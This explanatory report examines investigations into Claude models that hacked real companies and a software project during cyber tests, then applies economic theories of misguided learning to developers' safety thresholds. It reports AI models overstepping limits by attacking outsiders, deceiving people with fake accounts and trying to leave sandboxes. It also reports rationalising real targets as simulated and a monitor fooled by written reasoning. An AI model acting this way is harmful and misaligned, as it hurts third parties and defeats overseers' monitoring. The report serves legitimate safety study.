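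The September report also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own exercise impossible and tried to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the command from working. It tried seven more times during the run, and meanwhile broke into an outsider's machine. Anthropic's first search missed this run, and staff found it only after they began collecting records for METR. A wider search, starting from about 481 million records, found nothing else as serious.

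### Reading the model's reasoning

Current models write out their reasoning before they act, and Anthropic used this reasoning as its main source in both July and September. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would not be acceptable, then concluded in the same passage that the internet was probably simulated. The research model wrote about 50,000 tokens on whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the model could reach it.

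Anthropic had already quoted Mythos 5's early doubt in July, and it changed its mind mainly about how far to trust the conclusion that followed. A model does not write down everything that affects its choices, and a reason it does write down may come after a choice instead of leading to it.

One of Anthropic's automated monitors made the same mistake. When Anthropic ran it on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the written reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

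To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet, Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run to fresh copies of the model that had not seen the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised about 1% of the evidence as real, described 72% as part of a simulation, and ignored the question for the other 27%. The gap was smaller for the research model, whose fresh copies judged 66% of the evidence to be real, compared with 31% in the original run.

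The comparison is a little unfair to the original models. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether the evidence was real, but the originals had to raise the question themselves. The originals had also read that they had no internet access, which gave them a reason to discount realistic details, since test designers include such details on purpose, as Anthropic pointed out in July.

But that reason weakens as evidence accumulates. Suppose the instructions lead a model to assign a 99% probability to the internet being simulated, and each sign of reality is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After one sign, the probability that the internet is real is still only about 3%. After five, it is about 71%. This calculation assumes that the signs are independent, but a very good simulation would reproduce many of them at once. Mythos 5 could reasonably have started with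 the wrong assumption, but it kept that assumption for well over a thousand steps and never systematically tested it.

### Questioning the model partway through

Anthropic also cut the record at many points, inserted a question from a human and collected the model's replies. Shortly after Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its replies acknowledged that its actions might affect the real world. That share fell to about 15% within 200 steps and was near zero by the time the model published the package, even though the model had seen more evidence in the meantime that it was on the real internet.

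Lost memory explains some of this. During a long run, the software replaces the full record with a summary, and the answers jumped after one of these replacements. But the steepest fall came long before the first replacement.

The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary replies and 27% of replies that the question described as private notes. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing after it had admitted some chance of harm, it took back the admission 56% of the time and stopped or did less only 7% of the time. In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called this a lazy hedge and lowered the figure to 1 or 2%.

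Opus 4.7 replied 75% of the time that it had permission to attack the real company. When Anthropic then asked who had granted that permission, the model replied every time that it had none. The second question is somewhat leading, and Anthropic found that small changes in wording altered the replies. The replies are therefore better evidence of a model's inconsistency than of its beliefs.

### Replaying the episode with altered evidence

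Resampling tests the July explanation most directly because it does not depend on the model's account of itself. Anthropic went back to two points in Mythos 5's run, one before the model had done any harm and one where it was about to decide to publish the package. Anthropic edited the record to make the internet look more clearly real or more clearly fake, then let the model continue for five turns.

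At the later point, Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of replays, and evidence of a real internet raised that share to about 88%. But it went ahead with the attack in about 45% of replays whichever evidence it saw. If a false belief that the target wasn't real had been the only cause, the attacks should have become less common as that belief weakened.

The belief did matter once the model had no room for doubt. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. But a model that holds back when it knows a system is real is still reckless if it goes ahead when the system may well be real.

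A reminder to stay within the exercise also worked, but less well after a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 40% when three of its own turns came in between, and in none without a reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity led it to continue.

The other two models responded differently. Opus 4.7 engaged with the real company's systems in about 69% of replays, and a record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the figure to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was reading rather than attacking. A firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The July explanation, that a model confuses real systems with simulated ones, fits Opus 4.7 poorly because its mistake was about what it was permitted to do.

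Anthropic's most encouraging finding in July was that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions gave it a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping, it would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If the same tendency governed each decision, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

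One result supports the operational explanation. When Anthropic told the research model that it could abandon a broken test without penalty, the model abandoned the test in every replay within four turns of losing its target. A working way to exit the test might therefore have prevented that incident, and perhaps the one in January, when Opus 4.6 kept trying to quit.

Replays have weaknesses too. Another Claude model simulated the outside computers' responses, and the record still contained the model's earlier misconduct, which may encourage further misconduct. AI graders classified most of the results and may have been too strict or too lenient. Such an error should affect both conditions similarly, so Anthropic has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

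### Looking inside the model

Anthropic used two tools to compare what the models wrote with their internal activity. One turns the activity into a short description in English. The other measures how closely the models' activity resembles the pattern that usually comes before a particular word.

In 234 steps, Mythos 5 called its environment simulated. In 44 of those steps (19%), the first tool produced a description in which the systems were real. The second tool found signs of words such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The model had not written any such words.

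These results are weak, as Anthropic acknowledges. The first tool can produce false descriptions, and its 19% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often it gives the same description when the systems really are simulated. It also described some answers as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the phrase may only describe the text. Without the replays, this evidence would not have justified withdrawing the July account.

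### Running newer models through a similar situation

To test whether the problem went beyond a few unlucky runs, Anthropic built new exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. An AI auditor simulated the outside world. Across 150 runs, Anthropic counted how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In a second set of tasks, which did not involve hacking exercises, it counted attempts to leave a sandbox.

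| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Every model took part in the same kind of exercise, so Mythos 5's 82% rate suggests a cause in the model itself. The later models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had much lower rates, roughly 30%. But three older models had even lower rates, which doesn't fit Anthropic's suggestion in July that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. Older models may also do less harm partly because they are less able to. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 was the worst of its released models in every replication, but its own figures show that Sonnet 4.6 had a higher rate of attempts to leave the sandbox.

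The percentages do not predict behaviour in normal use, because the auditor tried to provoke misconduct and nobody knows how often real users set a model an impossible task. The test also cannot distinguish a model that makes excuses from one that behaves recklessly only in simulations it has correctly identified, a flaw Anthropic could not remove. Whenever a model did serious harm in the hacking exercise, it had correctly written that something about the situation was fake.

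In November, Anthropic ran a larger test called Siren, with more than 1,700 scenarios in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Mythos 5 misused material outside its sandbox in 25.8% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and the newest models in 0.6 to 1.6%, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the newest models also mentioned that they might be in a test in 43 to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29 and 36% for the two older models. The researchers could not tell whether the improvement came from training or from the models suspecting a test.

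### A cause in the developer's own decisions

An explanation that attributes an incident to the model itself needs as much testing as one that attributes it to external causes, because "the model was misaligned" does not explain how it became misaligned. Anthropic searched its training data and found no single root cause, though it did find one decision it now regrets.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first included early forms of exercises meant to teach the model to accept limits, for example by rewarding it for admitting a task was impossible. The second left them out, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version.

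Anthropic later trained a copy of the model from a point midway through the original training, using a wider set of such exercises. It scored both models for biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The median was 2 for the copy and 4 for the released Mythos 5. Since both started from the same point, this is fairly good evidence that such training reduces biased reasoning. It doesn't prove that the original exercises would have prevented the incident, because the copy was trained on more exercises, which were also better developed.

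### Two causes, each necessary

Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed off. This is almost certainly right and is compatible with the September account. By the but-for test, the open connection and the model's readiness to continue despite signs that its targets were real were both causes of the Mythos 5 incident. If either had been absent, the security company's database would have stayed closed. The July account was right about the connection but wrong to treat it as a reason to give the model's readiness less weight, an error that Kelley's discounting principle would predict.

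AISI's incident helps separate the two causes because AISI had deliberately connected its models to the internet. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. In 10 of those runs, AISI found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press for its approval, but the code was never approved.

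XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the number of runs for the two models involved. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35 runs, or about 3%. The other five models took no such actions in a combined 44 runs. All seven models had internet access, so access alone cannot explain the difference.

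The Record reported that AISI said its own design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree". The instructions for some of its exercises had mistakenly prohibited the intended solution.

AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of this incident on 23 October. AISI (2026) examined how alignment failures had contributed, and its experiments supported the same conclusion as Anthropic's September replays. AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of the model's work so far, edited to explain that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. It often agreed that the attack would be harmful and then carried it out.

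In Anthropic's September replays, by contrast, an outright statement had stopped Mythos 5. The placement of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement immediately before the model's next action, while AISI put its own in a summary, and the effect of reminders had faded within a few turns.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also compared models by replaying the incident from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Anthropic thinks improved training may have helped newer models do better, but AISI cannot rule out that they behaved well because they recognised a test, according to XenoSpectrum.

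### What each explanation means for the next decision

If the July explanation is right, the developer should seal its test environments and can then carry on much as before. It need not change its estimate of the safe threshold, because the model was only following instructions in what it mistakenly treated as an exercise. If the September explanation is right, the model could do harm wherever it has a hard task, a network connection and weak safeguards, so the developer also has to reconsider who gets access to it.

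Suppose a developer runs 100,000 tests, one in 1,000 has an accidental internet connection, and the model does harm in 20% of those. That makes 20 incidents. If better checks make accidental connections ten times rarer, the number falls to two. If the developer instead trains the model to do harm in only 8% of connected tests, it falls to eight. Both measures together reduce it to 0.8. In testing, better checks can therefore prevent more incidents than better training, but they don't protect customers who deliberately connect the model to the internet.

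Anthropic has reason to think that ordinary customers are at little risk, because they rarely ask for a cyberattack and its released models have filters that block such work. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic said in July that these filters would have stopped the incidents. Anthropic later tested this claim by running the filters on the records of the first three incidents, and found that the filters would have blocked all three. A more general safeguard in its programming tool would have stopped two of them.

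Some selected partners, however, use Mythos 5 without the cyber filters. For them, protection depends much more on the model's own behaviour, and a threshold based on the July account would have been too high. In August, Anthropic said it was preparing rules for these partners.

Anthropic had already written rules for outside testers. Testers must seal the test environment by default, check the seal before each evaluation, and confirm that the task has a solution. They must also give the model limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that may turn out to be false. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models until these rules were in place. The operational explanation was incomplete, but it led to sensible repairs, which Anthropic made before it had finished investigating the model.

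The September explanation led Anthropic to add a pre-release test it had never tried before, a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution and mixes signs that it is real with signs that it is simulated. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that by November the system card for Mythos 5.2 (the safety report that accompanies a new model) had a section on publishing harmful material in public software libraries.

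### Irregular's position

Most of what is public about Irregular's role comes from its client, Anthropic. In July, Anthropic said that Irregular had helped with the review and was conducting its own investigation. It also said that neither company had known about the open connection. Irregular had chosen the fictional company name that matched a real one. The September report refers only to an "evaluation partner", but SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* names Irregular as the builder of all four tests.

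It is unclear whether Irregular accepts that the cause was a "misunderstanding", or what its own investigation found. A misunderstanding could mean that Irregular departed from Anthropic's instructions or that Anthropic never gave clear ones. Finding out which would require the contract, the messages between the two companies and a record of who was supposed to check the connection, because replaying the model cannot show this. Irregular has a commercial reason to avoid a public dispute, since AI developers are its customers. OpenAI relied on Irregular in August to help judge how dangerous Astra was.

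### Meta and Google

Meta and Google had similar incidents. CNN reported Meta's in August 2026 in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and the next month Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during tests. Kumari groups the Meta case, which involved the model Muse Spark, with others that exposed weak test environments and access controls.

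That explanation resembles Anthropic's in July and, like it, may be true but incomplete. Google has confirmed that the intrusions happened, but not what caused them. It is unclear whether either company has replayed its incident with altered evidence or tested other models in the same situation, so neither case is yet good evidence for or against a fault in the model. Both companies have reason to look for one, because AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other models also took unauthorised actions in simulated scenarios, as The Indian Express reports. The fault is therefore probably not peculiar to Anthropic's training.

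### METR's investigation

Anthropic designed its tests, used its own models as graders and interpreted the results. Its account is more credible because it withdrew a more comfortable explanation, and it released the Mythos 5 record so that others could check the analysis. But an outside investigator could still reach a different conclusion, especially about decisions Anthropic's staff made.

Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR is allowed to see records from outside the period of the incidents and to interview employees, who may share confidential information with it. The first term was eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. If METR began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, that term ended in early November.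 METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

METR did publish a different review on 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed part of a report Anthropic had written in August. The reviewers worked only from that report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing. The incident investigation gives METR access to the original records and the people involved, which it would need to establish why the connection was open and why nobody noticed for months.

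## Why might blaming outside causes keep a wrong threshold in place?

Anthropic held its first explanation of the Claude incidents for about six weeks, then dropped it after re-running the episodes. A developer that doesn't run such a test could keep a mistaken explanation for much longer, because a wrong belief about outside causes can make the developer's results match what it expected. The theory of misguided learning explains how this can happen even to someone who reasons correctly from every new result.

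### The manager who blames his team

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, describe a person whose results follow the equation

q = Q(e, a, φ) + ε

Here q is the result in one period, e is the action the person chooses, a is the person's ability, φ (phi) is an outside condition that never changes, and ε is chance. The person sees the result but has to infer φ.

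The person is wrong only about ability. True ability is A, but the person is certain that it is a higher number, ã, and never revises this belief. The person starts with a correct range of expectations about φ, updates them by the rules of probability, and chooses whatever action looks best for the current period.

The theory also depends on some assumptions about Q. Results improve with ability and with the outside condition. Each condition has one best action, which is higher when the condition is better. Greater ability lowers the best action or barely changes it. Delegation fits these assumptions, since a manager should delegate more if the team is able and less if he is able himself.

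In the simplest version,

Q = a + φ − L(e − φ)

where L is the loss from choosing an action that does not match the outside condition. The loss is zero when e equals φ and grows with the gap in either direction, by less than one unit for each unit of mismatch.

Suppose a manager has an ability of 10 but believes it is 16. His team's motivation, φ, is 20. He chooses how much freedom to give the team, and each unit of difference between that freedom and φ reduces output by half a unit. He starts by giving 20 units, which happens to be right, and expects an output of 36, but output averages 30.

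He does not doubt himself, so he decides that the team is less motivated than he thought. A motivation of 16 would explain the result, because 16 + 16 is 32, and subtracting 2 for giving the team too much freedom leaves 30. He cuts the team's freedom to 16. This creates a real mismatch, so output falls to 28 and he lowers his opinion of the team again.

| Round | Freedom he gives | Output he expects | Output he gets | Motivation he infers |
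|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 36 | 30 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 28 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 29.3 | 26.7 | 11.6 |
| In the end | 8 | 24 | 24 | 8 |

He stops at 8 because output finally matches his forecast of 24. He then has no reason to change his mind, although output is 6 units lower than when he began and the team is as motivated as ever.

If company rules had fixed the team's freedom at 20, he would have settled on an estimate of 16 for its motivation, and output would have stayed at 30. Heidhues and colleagues call his learning self-defeating because being able to act on what he learns makes both his beliefs and his results worse.

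The problem also gets worse when mistakes do more damage. If each unit of mismatch lowers output by two-thirds of a unit instead of half, the manager ends up believing that motivation is 2, and output falls to 18. The larger losses don't help him learn from his mistakes, because he counts the lower output as evidence against the team.

Heidhues and colleagues compare this with what the management writers Manzoni and Barsoux call the "set-up-to-fail syndrome". A manager responds to disappointing work with closer control and duller tasks, the employee loses motivation, and the work gets worse. In the theory φ stays fixed, but here the manager's control changes the employee's motivation.

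The theory also predicts that an overconfident person may grow too pessimistic about a task and give up on it too easily. For example, the manager might replace a good team, or a developer might replace a good contractor.

### Why underconfidence limits itself

Now suppose the manager believes his ability is 4 instead of 10. He gives the team 20 units of freedom, expects an output of 24 and gets 30. He concludes that the team's motivation must be 32 and gives the team 32 units of freedom. He expects an output of 36, but that is too much freedom and output drops to 24. He lowers his estimate of motivation to 24 and gives the team 24 units of freedom. He expects 28 and gets 28, so he stops there.

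The underconfident manager's error about himself is the same size as the overconfident manager's, but he loses 2 units of output instead of 6. Both managers choose a wrong action, which lowers output. The lower output corrects the underconfident manager's opinion of the team, which was too high, but seems to confirm the overconfident manager's opinion, which was already too low. Heidhues and colleagues proved that an underconfident person's loss in this version can never exceed the size of the error about ability, while an overconfident person's loss can be many times the error.

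Overconfidence does no lasting harm if ability and the outside condition affect results only through their total, because overrating one and underrating the other cancel out. A manager who overrates himself by 6 and underrates the team by 6 still knows their combined ability, and he will choose the right effort if that is all he needs to know.

### A developer with the wrong threshold

Heidhues and colleagues note that the variable *a* need not represent ability. It can stand for any fixed, overoptimistic belief, including one about a technology. For an AI developer, *a* could be the belief that the safe operating threshold is higher than it is, and the unknown condition could be the danger from outsiders.

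This example uses invented numbers and simplifies their theory. Suppose the true safe level is 80, on a scale that combines capability and use, but the developer believes it is 100. Outsiders cause 2 incidents a month whatever the developer does. The system causes one more a month for each unit above 80 at which the developer runs it.

The developer operates at level 90 and sees 12 incidents a month. It believes that the system causes none below 100, so it concludes that outsiders cause all 12. It forecasts 12 incidents a month and is right every month for a year. More months at level 90 won't contradict its belief, because the record fits a threshold of 80 with 2 outside incidents a month, a threshold of 85 with 7, and any threshold of 90 or more with 12 equally well.

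Then the developer moves to level 100. It expects 12 incidents and sees 22. It must now either doubt its threshold or decide that the outside danger has grown. If it chooses the second explanation every time, its estimate of the outside danger changes with its own level:

| Level | Incidents a month | Incidents it blames on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 | 2 |
| 90 | 12 | 12 |
| 100 | 22 | 22 |
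| 110 | 32 | 22 |
| 120 | 42 | 22 |

Between 80 and 100, the supposed outside danger rises by exactly as much as the developer raises the level. Anyone using Kelley's method of looking for what varies with the event would suspect the level. Above 100, the supposed outside danger stops rising, because the developer now accepts that each extra unit causes an incident. At level 110 it expects 22 + 10 = 32 incidents and sees 32. A developer that explains away the surprises on the way up to 100 will therefore find its forecasts accurate again as the system becomes more dangerous.

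The false belief may also start a spiral, depending on how the developer responds to it. If the developer keeps the level at 90, ten avoidable incidents continue to happen each month. If it decides that growing attacks mean more defenders need the model, and raises the level to 100, incidents rise to 22, which seems to confirm its belief about the attacks, as in the manager's spiral. But a developer that fears attackers may well restrict access instead. If it cuts the level to 80, incidents fall to 2, and its mistake does no further harm unless it concludes that the attackers have gone away and raises the level again.

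### Separating the explanations by changing the level

The developer could test its belief by lowering its operating level from 90 to 80. There will still be 12 incidents a month if outsiders cause all of them, but only 2 if the safe threshold is actually 80. Lowering the level is safer than raising it because it exposes nobody to extra danger, although a developer that is sure of its threshold will expect only to lose business. Microsoft changed its limit in both directions in 2023, cutting Bing's chat sessions to five turns and then lengthening them in steps.

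Real incidents also vary by chance. If they arrive independently, an average of 12 a month will usually mean between 5 and 19 in any given month, and an average of 22 will usually mean between 13 and 31. These ranges overlap, so one month at each level could mislead the developer. Three months at each would give totals of about 36 and 66, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce.

Outside conditions may change at the same time as the level. Suppose the true threshold is 100 and outsiders cause 12 incidents a month at level 90. In the month when the developer moves to 100, a new attack method spreads and adds 10 incidents. The developer sees 22, the same number it would see if the threshold were 80. To distinguish the two cases, it can raise the level for a randomly chosen half of its customers. The new attack method should affect both halves, but exceeding the true threshold should cause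 extra incidents only in the half with the higher level.

Even that comparison fails if a higher level attracts more attackers. A more capable or more widely used model is a better target, and attackers might cause one extra incident for each unit above 80. At every level, the total would then be the same as if the developer's own system were causing the extra incidents, so the developer could not tell the two explanations apart by changing the level.

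The developer can choose the level well without knowing how much each cause contributes, because harm grows with the level whether it comes from attackers or from the model's own mistakes. The manager who knows only the total ability of himself and his team is in the same position. But the developer does need to know which cause to repair, because better filters may stop attackers but will do little about a model that makes dangerous mistakes with ordinary users.

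Lowering the level can also mislead the developer. Attackers who have learned to get around a filter still know how after the developer restricts access. If they keep causing incidents at the old rate, the developer may conclude that the level never mattered.

### Laboratory experiments

The developer's incidents are invented, but *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* (Götte and Kozakiewicz, 2022) reports an economics experiment with real people. In it, 171 men, mostly students at the University of Bonn, took an intelligence test. A week later they estimated how they had ranked, then made four guesses at each of six hidden whole numbers between −10 and 10. Their pay rose with their true rank and with the hidden number, and fell as their guess got further from that number. After a guess they saw roughly what they had earned, with tables listing every combination of rank and number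 that would explain it.

A man who overrated himself would find his pay disappointing and could blame either his rank or the number. In half the rounds, the feedback always reflected his latest guess. In the control rounds, it was always based on his first guess, so acting on a wrong belief could not produce new misleading evidence.

There were 79 overconfident men, who overrated their rank by about 30 percentile points on average. Their guesses were too low by the following amounts:

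| Guess | New feedback each time | Feedback on first guess only |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Third | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Fourth | 4.5 | 2.7 |

The overconfident men's guesses got worse only when they received new feedback, as the theory predicts. Without the comparison to men who received none, weaker reasoning could have explained the errors, because overconfident men had scored lower on the test. The 79 underconfident men first guessed too high by 3.1, then reduced that error to about 1.6. The 13 who had judged their rank correctly guessed accurately on average.

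The spiral was small. Most of the overconfident men's error came from their first inference, and two more rounds of feedback added only 0.8 to it. By the fourth guess the error was about 40% smaller than the theory predicted, and the change from the third guess to the fourth could easily have been chance. Götte and Kozakiewicz attribute the shortfall to men who revised their opinion of themselves, which the theory rules out. By the end, the average overestimate among the overconfident had fallen from 29 percentile points to 16.5, but almost 80% of them were still overconfident.

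Pride made the problem worse. In a second experiment, 155 participants did the same task, but their pay depended on a stranger's rank. Those who overrated the stranger ended an average of 1.1 closer to the hidden number than those who overrated themselves. About 27% of them eventually judged the stranger's rank correctly, compared with 18% of the overconfident men judging their own. Some misguided learning remained even when pride was not at stake, so a mistaken belief can be enough to start it.

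Marray, Krishna and Tang (2020) used a more familiar situation, a student with a harsh marker, in *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals*. They recruited 226 people online and analysed the 189 who passed attention checks. Each person took five short quizzes, and a computer gave credit for only half their correct answers. People knew that the marker was unfair but not how unfair. After each quiz, they saw their mark and bid for a chance to take another quiz with fair marking. The researchers used these bids to work out how harsh each person thought the marker was.

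In a statistical model that controlled for their earlier beliefs, the overconfident people's estimate of the share of correct answers that earned credit fell by about 0.05 over the five rounds, but a direct comparison of the first and last rounds showed no clear change. They also cut their time on each quiz by about 14 seconds more per round than the others did, though the difference was only weakly significant. Underconfident people did not learn as the theory predicts. Marray and colleagues suggest that people's pride depended little on these quizzes, so they may have been willing to revise their opinion of themselves.

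In both experiments people arrived with their confidence already formed, so something else about overconfident people might explain part of the results. In *The Dark Side of Overconfidence*, Drobner and Orhun (2023) planned to change confidence directly by randomly giving 2,000 Americans an easy or a hard logic quiz. Two evaluators would then pay each person, one according to rank and the other by tossing a coin, but participants wouldn't know which was which. Only people who got a high payment from one and a low payment from the other would continue to a second task, where only the first evaluator would pay them. Effort in this task would earn money only if that evaluator rewarded performance.

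Suppose someone is 80% sure she ranked in the top half, but the true chance is 60%. If the first evaluator pays her nothing, she should think there is a 40% chance that this evaluator rewards performance. Because she is overconfident, she puts the chance at only 20%, so she has less reason to work hard. If the first evaluator had paid her well, her overconfidence would have made her too optimistic about the rewards for effort.

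*Misguided Effort* (2025) found that both overconfident and underconfident people drew mistaken conclusions about how much they would gain from effort, and their later effort suffered. This is good evidence that a wrong belief about oneself can lead to a wrong belief about one's surroundings and then to a worse decision. However, the study included only one round of feedback, so it cannot show whether the error would grow.

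People who fail don't always blame someone else. Götte and Kozakiewicz cite a team experiment by Coutts and colleagues in which people judged themselves too favourably but did not blame their teammate for bad results.

### Would a rational person not doubt himself?

The main objection to the theory is that it assumes the manager is certain of his ability, and he goes wrong because of that certainty. A rational person whose results kept disappointing him would eventually question his ability, as many of the men in Bonn did.

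Heidhues and colleagues partly address this with a version of their model in which the person starts out unsure of his ability and also sees a rough measure of his own contribution. If he reads that measure too generously, he becomes overconfident and reaches the same wrong belief about the outside condition. A developer that reviews its own conduct leniently after every incident could make the same mistake.

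*Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) drops the assumption of certainty in another way. Its decision-maker believes one account of the world but switches to a rival if the rival makes the observed results more likely by some set factor, such as ten. For the developer at level 90, the false account (a threshold of 100 and 12 outside incidents) and the true one (a threshold of 80 and 2 outside incidents) both predict 12 incidents a month, so the results are never more likely under the true account and the developer never switches to it.

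Ba proved that any degree of overconfidence can last against every possible rival account, including the true one. Mild underconfidence can also last, but greater underconfidence lasts only in certain ranges. An overconfident person tends to settle on one action, where a wrong belief about the outside condition can explain the results perfectly. An underconfident person keeps overshooting and correcting, and may end up alternating between two actions. No single value of the outside condition can explain the results of both, so a rival account with a more accurate estimate of the person's ability fits better and replaces the original. The developer's test of trying different levels works for the same reason.

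The proof shows that overconfidence can last, but only if the person starts with a firm belief close to the one that confirms itself. If the person is more open to other explanations, one of them will always replace the overconfident belief. Considering too many explanations at once is also risky, because one may fit a few early results by luck and replace even a true explanation. A developer should therefore be willing to doubt its threshold, but one unusual month is a poor reason to change it.

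People may also stop looking for other explanations. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2023) models a decision-maker who worries less about having the wrong explanation when that explanation fits past results well. A year of accurate forecasts at level 90 would reduce that worry.

Hestermann and Le Yaouanq (2021) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Experimentation with Self-Serving Attribution Biases*. They agree that overconfident people blame their surroundings too much, but in their theory people can change their surroundings and remain open to learning about themselves. Overconfident people soon become dissatisfied, try one setting after another, and find that each one disappoints them. Underconfident people can stay in poor surroundings that they should have left.

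The disagreement depends on whether the person sees results under different conditions. A manager who always has the same team can keep blaming it. If he works with five teams and all five disappoint him, he has much better evidence about his own role. Similarly, if a developer blames a contractor and then has the same incidents with a new one, it should be less confident that the first contractor was at fault.

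Underconfidence can also be the error that lasts. *Rationally Misplaced Confidence* (Lemoine, 2018) models learners whose ability and effort reinforce each other, and finds that even fully rational learners misjudge their ability on average. They become overconfident if greater effort makes results much less predictable, and underconfident if it makes results more predictable or doesn't affect their predictability.

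### Where the comparison with an AI company is weak

The manager sees only his total output, while a developer can also read the record of each incident and use resampling, as Anthropic did, without changing its deployment level. The theory applies best to a developer that counts incidents and assigns a cause to each without investigating, or to harms such as slow changes in users' mental health, where the cause is hard to determine from individual records.

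In the theory, the outside condition also stays fixed, so the manager has unlimited time to settle on a false belief. AI developers release new models every few months, and attackers, users and safeguards keep changing, so a developer may never spend long enough at one level for a false belief to become stable. But constant change also gives the developer a plausible outside explanation for every surprise.

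Misguided learning needs frequent results. A developer might see 12 minor incidents a month but no catastrophes. With no catastrophes to misinterpret, it will have to base its estimate for them on tests and expert judgement.

A company's engineers may also doubt a threshold that its executives accept, and outside reviewers such as METR may challenge both groups. This disagreement could correct an error that an individual would keep, unless the people who doubt the threshold have no say in the decision. Experiments in which students guess numbers are a poor guide to such disputes, and field studies of surgeons, managers and engineers are more relevant.

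Ba (2023) found that when two overconfident agents learn about a shared environment, their errors can reinforce each other in many settings. Two AI companies that both set their thresholds too high might each see the other's incidents as proof that attackers are getting worse everywhere. Competition need not favour the more accurate company either. *Which misspecifications persist* describes a population in which beliefs spread when they lead to more profitable actions, so a belief that fits the evidence better can fail to spread if acting on it is less profitable. A company that correctly lowered its threshold could lose customers to one that did not.

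Finally, the manager is sincerely mistaken about the threshold and wants the best output he can get. A developer that blames outsiders, however, may privately suspect that its threshold is too high and keep it because lowering it would cost money. More evidence could help a developer that is mistaken, but one that already knows its threshold is too high needs an incentive to lower it.

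## Do organisations learn less from failures they blame on others?

Surgeons seem to learn less from their own failures than from their colleagues', as you would expect if people blame their own bad results on circumstances. But the main studies did not measure what the surgeons blamed, and the evidence about whole organisations is mixed.

A developer can also keep its threshold too high without blaming anyone. If a model escapes from a test and happens to do no damage, staff may count the event as a success and feel safer. Researchers have studied the effects of blame mainly in hospitals, and the effects of near misses mainly through experiments and disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

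### Heart surgeons

Heart surgery suits this research because hospitals record every death, and a death can result from the surgeon's technique, the patient's condition or both. *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) followed 71 surgeons in Massachusetts over ten years as they learned to do bypass operations without stopping the heart. It covered 6,516 operations, and about 3% of the patients died in hospital. The researchers adjusted for each patient's age and illnesses, and for lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals.

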